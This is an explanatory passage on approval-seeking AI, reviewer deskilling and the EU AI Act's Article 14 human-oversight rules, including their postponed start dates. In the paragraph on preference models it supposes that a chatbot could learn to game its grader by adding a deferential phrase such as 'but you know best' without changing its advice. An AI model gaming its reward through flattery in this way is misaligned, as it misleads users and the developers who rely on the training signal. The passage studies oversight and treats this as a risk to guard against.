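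Limits on objectives deal with this more directly. A system is less likely to learn how to get approval if its developer does not reward it for doing so. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard *preference model*, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. They suggest including empowerment in the training signal. But their automated grader sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best." A chatbot trained on that grader might learn to add the phrase without otherwise changing its answers. Outsiders also cannot easily check what a company rewards.

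Testing people's decisions without the system requires less trust in its developer. For a random sample of cases, reviewers can write down their own decision before they see the system's. Their employer can then check how often reviewers change their decisions and whether the changes make them more accurate. The employer could also use these records to detect a loss of skill. This method works better for reviewing code or scans, where someone can eventually establish the right answer, than for deciding whether to leave a partner.

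Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not most chatbots and video feeds.

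These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the sections of the Act that include Article 14.

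Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so having a person approve each decision is not enough. But it mainly covers what the system lets an overseer do. A company could provide clear instructions and an override button and still give its reviewers more cases than they can examine. Regulators would find this out only if they measured how often reviewers catch the system's mistakes.
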